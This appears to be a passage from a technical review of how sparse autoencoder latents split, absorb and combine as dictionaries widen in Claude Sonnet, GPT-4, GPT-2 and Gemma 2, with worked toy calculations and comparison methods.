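Splitting could affect how we interpret one of Templeton and colleagues' own results. They asked Sonnet several questions about itself and listed the latents that fired most strongly. One, from the 1-million-latent dictionary, is described as representing an AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. If a wider dictionary replaced it with separate latents for robots in films, philosophical essays on machine consciousness and forecasts of catastrophe, the interpretation would depend heavily on which of these fired when someone asked Sonnet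 how it felt. The broad latent can't show which. Templeton and colleagues caution that the latent's activity doesn't imply harmful goals.

Another training run might also split latents differently. This is a realistic worry because Paulo and Belrose found that, for Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries trained from different seeds were less alike than smaller ones. Two wide Sonnet dictionaries might each split the self-awareness latent into sensible parts but share none of those parts.

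### A 16-million dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They chose a layer near the end because it should contain many features, but avoided layers specialised for predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short for some of GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

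Only 7% of the latents were dead by the same 10-million-token test that Anthropic used. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die in their trials. Two changes made most of the difference:

- They started each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction.
- They added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active latents missed.

This leaves the GPT-4 dictionary with about 15 million alive latents, more than the widest Sonnet dictionary has, although it is only half as wide. The extra loss might also affect what the spare latents learn. Because they train on the remaining error, they may be more likely to learn content the dictionary lacked than to become finer versions of existing latents. Gao and colleagues don't test this.

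The dictionary still misses much of what GPT-4 uses. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider such scores too flattering, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 98.2% therefore doesn't mean that this dictionary is more complete than the widest one-layer dictionary, which kept 94.5% of the improvement from the one-layer model's MLP block.

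Gao and colleagues do not trace any GPT-4 latent from one dictionary width to another, so their work offers only indirect evidence about splitting in GPT-4. They trained GPT-4 dictionaries of about 128,000 and 1 million latents, but compared these with the 16-million-latent dictionary only by their scores on a set of classification tasks. They also ran out of compute before the widest dictionary converged, so they could not include it in a consistent series with narrower ones. If its latents were matched to those of a fully trained narrower dictionary, it would be hard to separate the effect of width from the effect of unfinished training.

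The classification tasks could have tested for splitting. Each of the 61 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, scored using the single latent that best predicts the answer. One task is to tell base64 from ordinary text. If a broad base64 latent split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded English, as in the one-layer model, no single latent would fire on all of the base64 and the score should fall. The effect might be weak, because the test uses each latent's value before the TopK step sets most of them to zero, and a latent that never fires on digits could still have a slightly higher value there than on ordinary prose. Gao and colleagues break the scores down by task for the 16-million-latent dictionary as its training progresses, which doesn't show how the base64 score changes with width.

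The public viewer covers dictionaries for GPT-2 small but only one for GPT-4, so a visitor can't look up a GPT-4 latent's counterpart at another width. OpenAI's announcement post, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, shows each latent with documents in which it activates. Willison's blog entry on the release, also titled *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, notes that the viewer's home page highlights some interesting examples. These documents and examples help a reader judge whether a chosen latent looks specific, but not whether it replaced a broader one.

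### Sparser latents and more specific latents

The GPT-4 paper's most direct statement about specificity is that features get "sparser and more specific" as autoencoders grow. Gao and colleagues say this while explaining a problem with automatic descriptions. Earlier work found a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the description "stop" scored well because the scoring method hardly penalises a description for being too broad. They expect this problem to get worse with scale.

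Imprecise labels could hide splits. If a narrow dictionary has a latent for "stop" and a wider one has a latent for "don't stop", both might receive the label "stop". Someone comparing labels would conclude that the two dictionaries contain the same latent.

The two parts of the remark need different evidence. Lower activity per latent follows from arithmetic. A TopK dictionary with n latents always has k active on a token, so the average latent fires on a share k/n of tokens. With k = 32, which Gao and colleagues use in several experiments, the average latent fires on one token in 4,096 in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and on one in 524,288 in a dictionary of 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues report that the typical latent's frequency and its average squared activation both fall with width, "as expected". But the average frequency would fall just as far if every additional latent represented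 something entirely new, so the drop can't be evidence for splitting.

The quantitative evidence in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" that wider dictionaries have more specific latents comes from GPT-2 small. The method looks for short token patterns that activate a latent. It takes a passage on which the latent fires, cuts it to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by any other token. These patterns generally described latents better in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is expected if wider dictionaries have narrower latents, though the method misses any meaning that a simple token pattern can't express.

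The evidence for GPT-4 itself is a handful of examples. Gao and colleagues mention latents that respond to one concept in several languages and latents for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. A latent for rings is narrower than the one-layer model's latent for abstract algebra and topology, but the two come from different models, so this isn't a split. They also concede that a large fraction of the latents' random activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning well, so even a very rare latent can mix unrelated things.

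### Sub-spaces and latents that stay broad

In an appendix to the same paper, Gao and colleagues examine whether latents fall into groups that use different dimensions of the residual stream. If they did, one could rotate the axes and reorder the latents so that each group's encoder vectors had non-zero entries only in its own block of dimensions. They searched for such an arrangement and found two groups with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of latents lie mostly in a sub-space with about 25% of the dimensions, and the other latents lie mostly in the remaining dimensions. They don't name the model in the appendix.

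The smaller group's latents fire on a narrower vocabulary. To measure this, Gao and colleagues worked out what share pᵥ of a latent's activity falls on each vocabulary token v, then computed an effective number of tokens:

m = exp(−Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ)

A latent that fires equally on four different tokens has m = 4. A latent with 90% of its activity on one token and 10% on another has an m of about 1.4. Every latent in the smaller group scored below 100, while some in the larger group reached 1,000.

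Latents tied to a few tokens were also common in the one-layer model, and the smaller group suggests they may be a large class in deeper models. But the measure can't detect splits among them. For example, a latent for every "the" and a latent for "the" in physics both have an effective number of one.

Another appendix comes closer to following latents across widths, but for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in many dictionaries, which differed in width and in other ways, and kept finding the same ones:

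| Latent | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|
| Grows stronger later in the passage | about 40% |
| Grows stronger earlier in the passage, except at the first position | about 35% |
| Marks the first position | about 30% |
| Responds to repetitive text | about 20% |

The first two were always the densest latents in the dictionary. They are about as broad as latents get, and they apparently remain when the dictionary is widened, which counts against any rule that every broad latent eventually splits. Extra latents on a theme are also not always finer versions of it. Some dictionaries have two latents for the first position, and both the first-position latent and the repetition latent seem always to have a partner with nearly the opposite decoder direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that these opposites result from imperfect training and cancel stray activations.

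*Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that released the Gemma 2 autoencoders, similarly reports that most latents activated less often as the dictionaries widened from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained.

### Tracing splits below a million latents

No known later study traces splits among a million or more latents, although one may exist. The methods exist at smaller widths. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries made for studying splitting, at six widths that double from 16,384 to 524,288, with matching sparsity coefficients. The widest has half as many latents as the narrowest Sonnet dictionary.

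*A is for Absorption* detects splits using a property that researchers can label in advance, the first letter of a token. A classifier identifies tokens that start with L, first from a single latent and then from two. If the second latent improves the F1 score sharply, the property is probably spread across both. The score rose sharply for L but barely changed for N. This method doesn't need two dictionaries or a similarity threshold. It could be used for San Francisco with enough labelled text about the city, but it is less useful for finding splits that nobody thought to look for.

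*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead compares whole dictionaries, trained on embeddings, which are vectors that represent entire texts. It matches each latent in the wider dictionary to the closest decoder direction in the narrower one. Some latents recurred almost unchanged, with similar firing and descriptions, while others had little in common even with their nearest neighbour. Neighbours were less similar in wider dictionaries and when more latents were active. Such a comparison can't prove that a latent split, but it would show whether the San Francisco case is typical.

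Doing this for Sonnet would take little compute. Comparing 1.0 million alive latents with 11.7 million takes about 12 trillion cosines. Anthropic hasn't published the length of Sonnet's activation vectors, but if each has 10,000 numbers, the comparison would take roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about 40 minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. The coverage and containment test would take more compute because it also requires running Sonnet and both dictionaries over a large sample of text.

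### What the large dictionaries settle

The San Francisco latent shows that splitting also occurs in models larger than a tiny one-layer model. It also shows that a large model's latents can split between ideas, and that the number of finer latents can grow about as fast as the number of alive latents. One example can't establish that either is typical. The published GPT-4 results are compatible with widespread splitting, but they would look much the same if wider dictionaries mostly added latents for new, rare topics.

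The claim about merging is untested at this scale, and it matters most to people who want to use a small dictionary as a summary of a large one. Nor has anyone tested whether finer latents affect the output differently from the latent they replaced.

Splitting showed no clear sign of stopping as the dictionaries grew. The San Francisco latents increased from two in the 4-million dictionary to eleven in the 34-million one. About 22 million latents in the larger dictionary were dead, which Templeton and colleagues attributed largely to training rather than to a lack of features left to find. They expected better training to reduce this number, and they thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all of Sonnet's features. The GPT-4 dictionary supports their explanation, since only 7% of its latents were dead.

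## Why training for sparsity splits broad latents

The losses that Anthropic and OpenAI used reward accurate reconstruction with little latent activity, and they have no term for how broad a latent should be. These losses are enough to split broad latents and to cause absorption and composition. In absorption, a broad latent stays inactive on cases that a narrower one covers. In composition, one latent represents a combination of simpler features. Toy examples show how each effect arises.

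### One topic with many specific cases

Suppose that on every token about San Francisco the activation vector is

x = s + δuⱼ

Here s is a direction that all these tokens share, uⱼ is one of n more specific directions (for the bridge, the weather, the hills and so on), and δ is the size of the specific part. All the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and the n specific ones are equally likely.

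A dictionary with one latent for the topic does best by adding the average of the n possible vectors, s + (δ/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ). The remaining error has a component of δ(1 − 1/n) along uⱼ and −δ/n along each of the other n − 1 specific directions. Its squared length is

δ²[(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n²] = δ²(1 − 1/n)

A dictionary with n latents can give each possible vector its own direction, which leaves no error. Only one latent fires on each token, so L0 is 1, the same as in the single-latent dictionary. With eleven specific directions and δ = 0.5, the single latent leaves a squared error of 0.227, about 18% of the vector's squared length of 1.25, and splitting removes all of it.

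This also explains why the broad latent disappears. If the wider dictionary kept a latent for s and added eleven more for the specific directions, the reconstruction would again be perfect, but two latents would fire on each token instead of one.

If the dictionary has room for only m latents on a topic with n specific directions, some directions must share a latent. The average error is then δ²(1 − m/n), whichever directions share. In this example, two latents for San Francisco, as in the 4-million dictionary, would leave an average error of 0.205, whether one of them covered the bridge and the weather or the bridge and the hills. Real topics are less symmetrical, so some groupings will be better than others. Still, groupings with nearly equal error would lead to the "messy" splits that Templeton and colleagues worried about, and two training runs could easily produce different ones.

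Each extra latent for a topic reduces the average error over all text by Pδ²/n, where P is the share of tokens about that topic. A latent for a new topic, with a direction of length 1 on a share Q of tokens, reduces it by Q. With the numbers above, another San Francisco latent reduces the error more only if the new topic is over 44 times rarer than San Francisco. Common, varied topics should therefore split first.

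An L1 penalty complicates this a little, because the n specific vectors are slightly longer than their average and reconstructing them takes slightly more activation. Let r be the length of the specific vectors and q the length of their average. The penalty, with coefficient λ, makes it optimal for each latent to fire λ/2 below full strength. Working through the loss, splitting lowers it on each of these tokens by

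(r − q)(r + q − λ)

Firing the broad latent lowers the loss only if q exceeds λ/2. Since r is larger than q, the expression is then always positive. So under this idealised loss, splitting any broad latent that lowers the loss lowers it further, provided the dictionary has enough spare latents. For a shared part of length 10, a specific part of length 5, eleven directions and λ = 5, the split reduces the squared error by 22.7 and increases the penalty by 5.3.

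### Splitting random variation

This calculation also holds when the specific directions are just random scatter around s, as long as the scatter is large enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an extreme example from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), in which the data are two round clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. The only real distinction is which cloud a point belongs to, so the natural dictionary would have one latent per cloud.

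Shi and colleagues report that 1,000 latents, constructed at random without looking at the data, have a lower loss (reconstruction error plus L1 penalty) than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7 on the grid tested. Each data point lies about 10 units from the centre of its cloud, in its own direction. With 1,000 latents, some usually point in roughly that direction and can reconstruct part of the scatter.

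The same paper reports a similar result in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to identify a sentence's indirect object. A two-valued property of position was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts. The researchers saw no recognisable meaning in these sets. According to Shi and colleagues, no known study establishes that these latents have distinct causal roles.

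### A parent that goes silent

Splitting needs extra latents, but absorption can happen between two latents that a dictionary already has. For example, suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", has direction a, and a child feature, the word "short", has direction b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is a when the parent occurs alone, with probability p₁₀, and a + b when both occur, with probability p₁₁.

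One possible dictionary has a latent for a, the parent, and a latent for b. Only the parent latent fires when the parent is alone, and both fire on "short", so L0 is p₁₀ + 2p₁₁. Alternatively, the second latent can use the direction a + b and reconstruct "short" by itself, while the parent latent does not fire. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls to p₁₀ + p₁₁. An ordinary encoder can do this by giving the parent latent the encoder vector a − b, so that its value is 1 on the activation a and 0 on a + b.

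L1 gives a smaller saving. If decoder directions must have length 1, the second latent's direction is (a + b)/√2, and it has to fire with strength √2 to reconstruct a + b. The penalty on "short" therefore falls from 2 to about 1.41, not to 1. With p₁₀ = 0.09 and p₁₁ = 0.01, the average costs per token are:

| | Two separate latents | Parent silent on "short" | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
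| L1, unit-length directions | 0.110 | 0.104 | 5.3% |

*A is for Absorption* proves the effect without penalizing the child latent's direction for growing longer, so the L1 saving in its proof equals the L0 saving in the table. The L1 penalty still favors absorption when that extra length is counted. Suppose the child latent takes over only a fraction t of the parent's direction. The penalty on "short" is then (1 − t) + √(1 + t²), which falls steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1.62 at t = 0.5 and 1.41 at t = 1. Training that follows the slope of an L1 loss can therefore reach absorption gradually, whereas L0 doesn't fall until the parent latent is completely inactive.

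Chanin and his co-authors also trained small autoencoders to see whether this happens in practice. They made artificial activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and gave the dictionary four latents. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, training recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on the joint inputs, and the direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The two independent features were unaffected.

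Less regular relationships between parent and child weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs containing both features. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both. So a latent can fire too weakly on its feature even without a strict hierarchy. The effect doesn't require superposition either, since the features in these experiments don't overlap.

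### Colours, shapes and combined latents

Composition can occur between independent features, whereas absorption depends on one feature implying another. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, reconstructing a coloured shape takes two active latents, but with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", it takes only one.

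If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to √2. The six latents already reconstructed the input perfectly, so using three more latents improves only sparsity.

The number of latents needed to represent combinations of features grows quickly. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 separate latents, but 1,000 combined ones. A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs, so a dictionary of a million latents can cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs in a large model. Each combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to how often its features occur together, so training should favour frequent combinations. This could explain latents such as the one for "the" in physics text in the one-layer model.

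TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but training can still favor combining features, because one latent that represents two features together frees one of the k places. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows by calculation that a limit on active latents can also distort individual directions. In its example, one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with a second feature on another 40%, and only one latent may fire at a time. If the latent's direction is purely that of the common feature, it misses the second feature on joint inputs, and the average squared error is 0.4. If its direction mixes the two in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, the error falls to 0.154, so the reconstruction term itself favors the mixture. A dictionary with one more latent could have zero error by using the pure direction when the common feature occurs alone and an equal mixture when both features occur.

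Trained dictionaries show some sign of this pressure. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary with their counterparts from a wider one, the average number of active latents fell.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

Sparsity alone gives no reason to stop splitting or combining, because it ignores the growing number of latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a criterion that takes this into account. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder, and prefer the dictionary with the shortest average message at a given level of error. Each active latent takes B bits to send its strength and about log₂ D bits to identify it among D latents, so a message takes at most roughly

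L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Doubling the width therefore adds one bit per active latent. A published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits of precision uses 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though this comparison slightly favors the dictionary, which loses about 7% of the variance.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. L0 is 1, but identifying the latent takes about 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which appears to be an error because it multiplies 1,999 by 7, while the formula requires adding them, for a total of about 2,006. This dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but 1.4 times as many rather than 10 times.

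Ayonrinde and colleagues examine when a particular split is worthwhile, using two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can represent them with two latents, one per feature, or with three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", so that no two ever fire together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, by exactly the probability that A and B occur together.

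For the message length, they use the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is the average number of bits needed to record whether a latent that fires with probability p is on. The separate latents cost H(p_A) + H(p_B). The three exclusive latents cost the sum of their own entropies. Here are the results if A and B each occur on 10% of tokens:

| Both occur on | Correlation | L0, separate → split | Bits, separate → split |
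|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0 | 0.200 → 0.190 | 0.938 → 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.17 | 0.200 → 0.175 | 0.938 → 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.200 → 0.150 | 0.938 → 0.859 |

If the features are independent, the third latent lowers L0 but lengthens the message. It starts to shorten the message once the features occur together about two and a half times as often as by chance. Minimising message length therefore rules out combining unrelated features, unlike minimising L0.

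Minimizing description length doesn't rule out every combination that looks redundant. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, with all nine combinations equally likely. Six separate latents then take 5.51 bits per input to encode, while nine combined ones take 4.53. The code treats each latent independently, so it doesn't use the fact that exactly one colour is always present. A person might still find the six latents easier to understand.

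Ayonrinde and colleagues also apply the criterion to hierarchies, using birds and animals. A code could record whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", even though it has a higher L0. The advantage is tiny for rare features. With the probabilities from the "short" example, the hierarchical code needs 0.516 bits, the absorbed pair needs 0.517, and plain parent and child latents, coded independently, need 0.550. Counting bits would therefore do little to discourage absorption in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Building a hierarchy into the code makes a larger difference, and some newer training methods do this.

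The evidence that favoring short descriptions leads to useful latents comes from images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes. Much wider and sparser dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, while denser ones had latents resembling small fragments. This is encouraging, but digits are far simpler than a language model's activations, and the criterion was used only to choose among finished dictionaries. It also measures how compactly a dictionary describes the activations, which needn't match how the model uses them.

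### Why a hierarchy is unstable

The small cases above don't settle whether some other arrangement of latents could preserve a hierarchy. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) argues that none can under the usual L1 loss, and that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". He derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can lower its loss.

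The condition for two latents i and j compares the cosine between their decoder directions with latent j's activation on tokens where latent i is off. It uses a rescaled activation, which is latent j's activation divided by its average over all tokens, minus 1. This value is −1 whenever latent j is off and usually a large positive number when it is on. The negative of the cosine must lie between the lowest and highest rescaled values found on tokens where latent i is off. The full condition applies the same idea to all the latents at once.

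Let latent i be "dog" and latent j be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range contains only −1. The cosine must then be 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary in which they are distinct can always lower its loss by changing them.

The problem disappears if "dog" stops firing on labradors, because "labrador" is then sometimes on while "dog" is off. If "labrador" fires at a steady strength on 1% of tokens, the range runs from −1 to 99, which allows any cosine. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds works for the same reason. Breed latents that never fire together satisfy the full condition as long as no two of their directions have a negative cosine and some tokens mention no dog. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the parts is "a dog of no other listed breed".

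He also considers an extremely wide dictionary. If two latents with different directions fire on the same activation, a single latent in the direction of their combined contribution could replace them with less total activation. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary therefore uses at most one latent per activation. Splitting continues until each ray from the decoder's offset has its own latent, which all activations on that ray can share. Activations very close to the offset need no latent.

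Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The GPT-4 dictionary had about 2,500 training activations per latent. The theory gives a reason to expect further splitting, but it doesn't predict which latents will split at a given width.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative activations. Dorrell shows that fixing the length of the decoder directions, as in 2023, has the same optima as including their length in the penalty, as for Sonnet. The TopK dictionary for GPT-4 is not covered.
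- The latents' activations can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. A real encoder has to compute them with one linear map and a ReLU, which restricts what it can represent.
- Training reaches a point where no small change helps. The conditions are necessary for this but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal.

Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 small dictionary. Among 3,700 of its more active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used for training. He found violations when he applied the same dictionary to French, German or computer code, often between latents that had become parent and child. For example, a latent for French loan words fired throughout French text, including everywhere a grammatical latent fired.

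The absence of violations on ordinary text supports the claim that training avoids strict hierarchies, but it is weaker evidence about looser hierarchies, which are presumably more common in language. If "labrador" fires at normal strength on a single token where "dog" does not fire, the pair will usually not count as a violation, because a rare latent's average activation is very small. The experiments in "A is for Absorption" also produced partial absorption with a child that sometimes occurred alone.

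Whether training gets close to an optimum is also an open question. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features. None recovered all the features, and none merged nested features as the known optimum for two features would suggest. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used about ten times as many active latents as there were features present, and most of their directions were far from the true ones. The four-latent experiments did find the absorbing solution, so how closely training follows the theory may depend heavily on the set-up. A dictionary with 34 million latents may not have reached the arrangement that minimises its loss.

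### What a split says about the model

These calculations don't involve the layers after the one the dictionary reconstructs. Suppose an early layer of Sonnet encodes whether a passage about San Francisco concerns the weather, and no later layer uses that information. It still adds a specific component to the activation vector, so a separate latent for it lowers the reconstruction error by as much as if the whole model relied on it. A split alone is therefore not evidence that the model uses the finer distinction.

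Still, if the finer latents from a split fire on recognisably different text and have different directions, the activations probably differ between those kinds of text. Composition weakens even this inference, because a "blue square" latent can arise when the activation contains a part for blue, a part for square and nothing specific to blue squares. If the latent's direction has a substantial component that the blue and square directions can't account for, the model might represent something about the combination itself. But showing that the model uses this component would require changing it and observing the output.

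The same caution applies when a broad latent disappears from a wider dictionary. The model may still represent San Francisco as a single topic and use that representation in later layers, since dropping the broad latent can lower the loss whether or not the model does this.

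## New concepts and finer versions of old ones

Splitting can't account for every latent that a wider dictionary adds. Some latents represent concepts that the narrower dictionary didn't cover, and counting latents doesn't distinguish these from finer versions of old ones. To tell the two kinds apart, Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts have their own latent at each width, and Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another to see whether they added anything new.

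### Earthquakes and London boroughs

The clearest case of a new topic in Sonnet is a group of earthquake latents in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries. They are near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, in the same neighbourhood as the San Francisco split. Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the 1-million dictionary, and the 1-million latents with the closest decoder directions didn't seem related to earthquakes either. The earthquake latents therefore have no obvious parent, but the 1-million dictionary may still contain some information about earthquakes, since the comparison used decoder directions and didn't check which latents fire on text about them.

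To measure coverage more broadly, the researchers followed the same procedure for each concept:

1. They gave Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They kept the five latents with the strongest activations.
3. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each of the five fires on.
4. A person judged whether any explanation picked out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

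The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

Coverage rose with width but was still incomplete at 34 million latents. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but that dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of 32). Some of the missing boroughs may have had a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague explanation, so 60% could be a little low.

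A more basic limitation is that the procedure records whether a specific latent exists but not where it came from. A latent for Camden might be new or might be one piece of an older latent for London, and either would raise coverage. An explanation that names only part of a concept also counts, so a concept stays covered even after its own latent has split.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues then asked what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other common meanings, and estimated how often each occurs by searching a sample resembling the dictionaries' training text. The search matched exact words, so it overcounted some concepts whose names have other meanings, such as the element lead.

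Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

The rule they found relates this frequency to the number of alive latents. If a dictionary has A alive latents, a concept becomes more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency reaches a value slightly below 1/A. The approximate thresholds are:

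| Dictionary | Alive latents | One mention in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents in the dictionary made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. The probability that a concept has a latent rises gradually along that curve, so a concept somewhat rarer than the threshold may still have one.

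By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 85 times too rare for the widest dictionary. Capturing it would take a dictionary with around a billion alive latents, or nearly 3 billion in total if 65% were dead again. Templeton and colleagues also reason that if each concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training text to be learned, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute scales with the product of width and training text, so it would rise by a factor of about 85², or 7,000.

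It is less clear why the threshold should be near 1/A. The researchers speculate about a link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency of roughly c/n, where c is a constant. If a dictionary's latents represented the A most common concepts, the rarest would have a frequency of c/A. This explains why the threshold falls as dictionaries grow, but not why c should be close to 1.

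The test for dead latents is imprecise, which may also matter a little at the largest width. A concept mentioned at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of being absent from the 10-million-token sample. But the rule also holds for the two narrower dictionaries, where this imprecision is much less of a problem, so it can't be the whole explanation.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides some independent support from a very different setting. Its small dictionaries, trained on embeddings of bird photographs, had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which few of the photographs show. This is only one concept, though. The Sonnet result also doesn't establish whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the language model's, because Templeton and colleagues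 used similar text for both.

They also warn that information can be present without a latent dedicated to it. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A borough without its own latent could similarly be present in the reconstruction as a combination of broader latents. Checking this requires examining the reconstruction, which was not part of the coverage experiment.

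### Inserting one latent into another dictionary

Leask and colleagues study whether latents in a wider dictionary represent new concepts or finer versions of old ones, using a method they call sparse autoencoder (SAE) stitching. They add the contribution of one latent from the wider dictionary to a narrower dictionary's reconstruction and measure whether the error falls.

Let x be an activation vector, x̂ the narrow dictionary's reconstruction and r = x − x̂ the part it misses. The borrowed latent has activation f and a decoder direction d of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error by

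‖r − f d‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f (d · r)

The change is negative only when d · r, the missing amount along d, is more than half of f. If the narrow dictionary already reconstructs most of what the latent contributes, adding it counts the same content twice and makes the error worse. (The dictionaries' fixed offsets also have to be combined, but they are nearly identical and make a negligible difference.)

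Leask and colleagues call a latent "novel" if it captures information that the narrow dictionary lacks, and a "reconstruction latent" if it represents much the same information as latents already in that dictionary. In practice, they count a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to the closest latent in the narrow dictionary is below the threshold described earlier (0.7 for GPT-2 small, 0.4 for Gemma 2).

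*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), which introduced the method, describes 0.7 as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", but a simple case gives about the same value. Suppose the narrow dictionary represents the content f d with one latent whose direction has cosine ρ with d. The latent's best approximation reproduces a fraction ρ² of the content along d, so inserting the borrowed latent changes the error by f²(2ρ² − 1), which is zero when ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

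The lower Gemma threshold doesn't fit this case. At a cosine of 0.4, one latent reproduces only 16% of the content, so the rest must come from elsewhere. Three mutually perpendicular latents with that cosine would together supply 48%, close to the break-even point. In Gemma, several narrow latents may often share the content of a single wide one, as Leask and colleagues also found in GPT-2.

In one of their GPT-2 examples, a dictionary of 1,536 latents has a novel latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest direction in the 768-latent dictionary has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error is 0.48 higher than the larger one's on tokens where this latent is inactive, and the gap grows to 0.77 on tokens where it is active and the smaller dictionary has no close match.

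### Swapping connected groups

A researcher can't simply add the reconstruction latents as well, because they overlap with the latents already there. Leask and colleagues instead link a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents joined directly or through a chain of links form a group. A swap replaces a group's narrow latents with all of its wide ones.

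For example, if a punctuation latent is linked to separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, and none of these has another link, the swap replaces one latent with three. If the comma latent is also linked to a second latent in the narrower dictionary, the swap must also remove that second latent. Groups like this are among the splits that do not nest.

The researchers moved in small steps from one dictionary to the next by inserting the novel latents one at a time and then swapping the groups. Insertions raise the average number of active latents, and swaps usually lower it. This worked for four successive doublings in GPT-2, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and for two public Gemma 2 dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

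The effect of swaps on reconstruction error is less certain. The main text says that both steps reduce it on average, but an appendix says that swaps generally increase it. Both could be true if a few swaps reduce the error a lot, and the appendix does leave outliers off its plot. Either way, the main benefit of swaps is sparsity, as the calculations about training would predict.

The full GPT-2 series has eight dictionaries, all trained on the same layer with the same sparsity penalty:

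| Width | Active latents per token | Mean squared error | Fall from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
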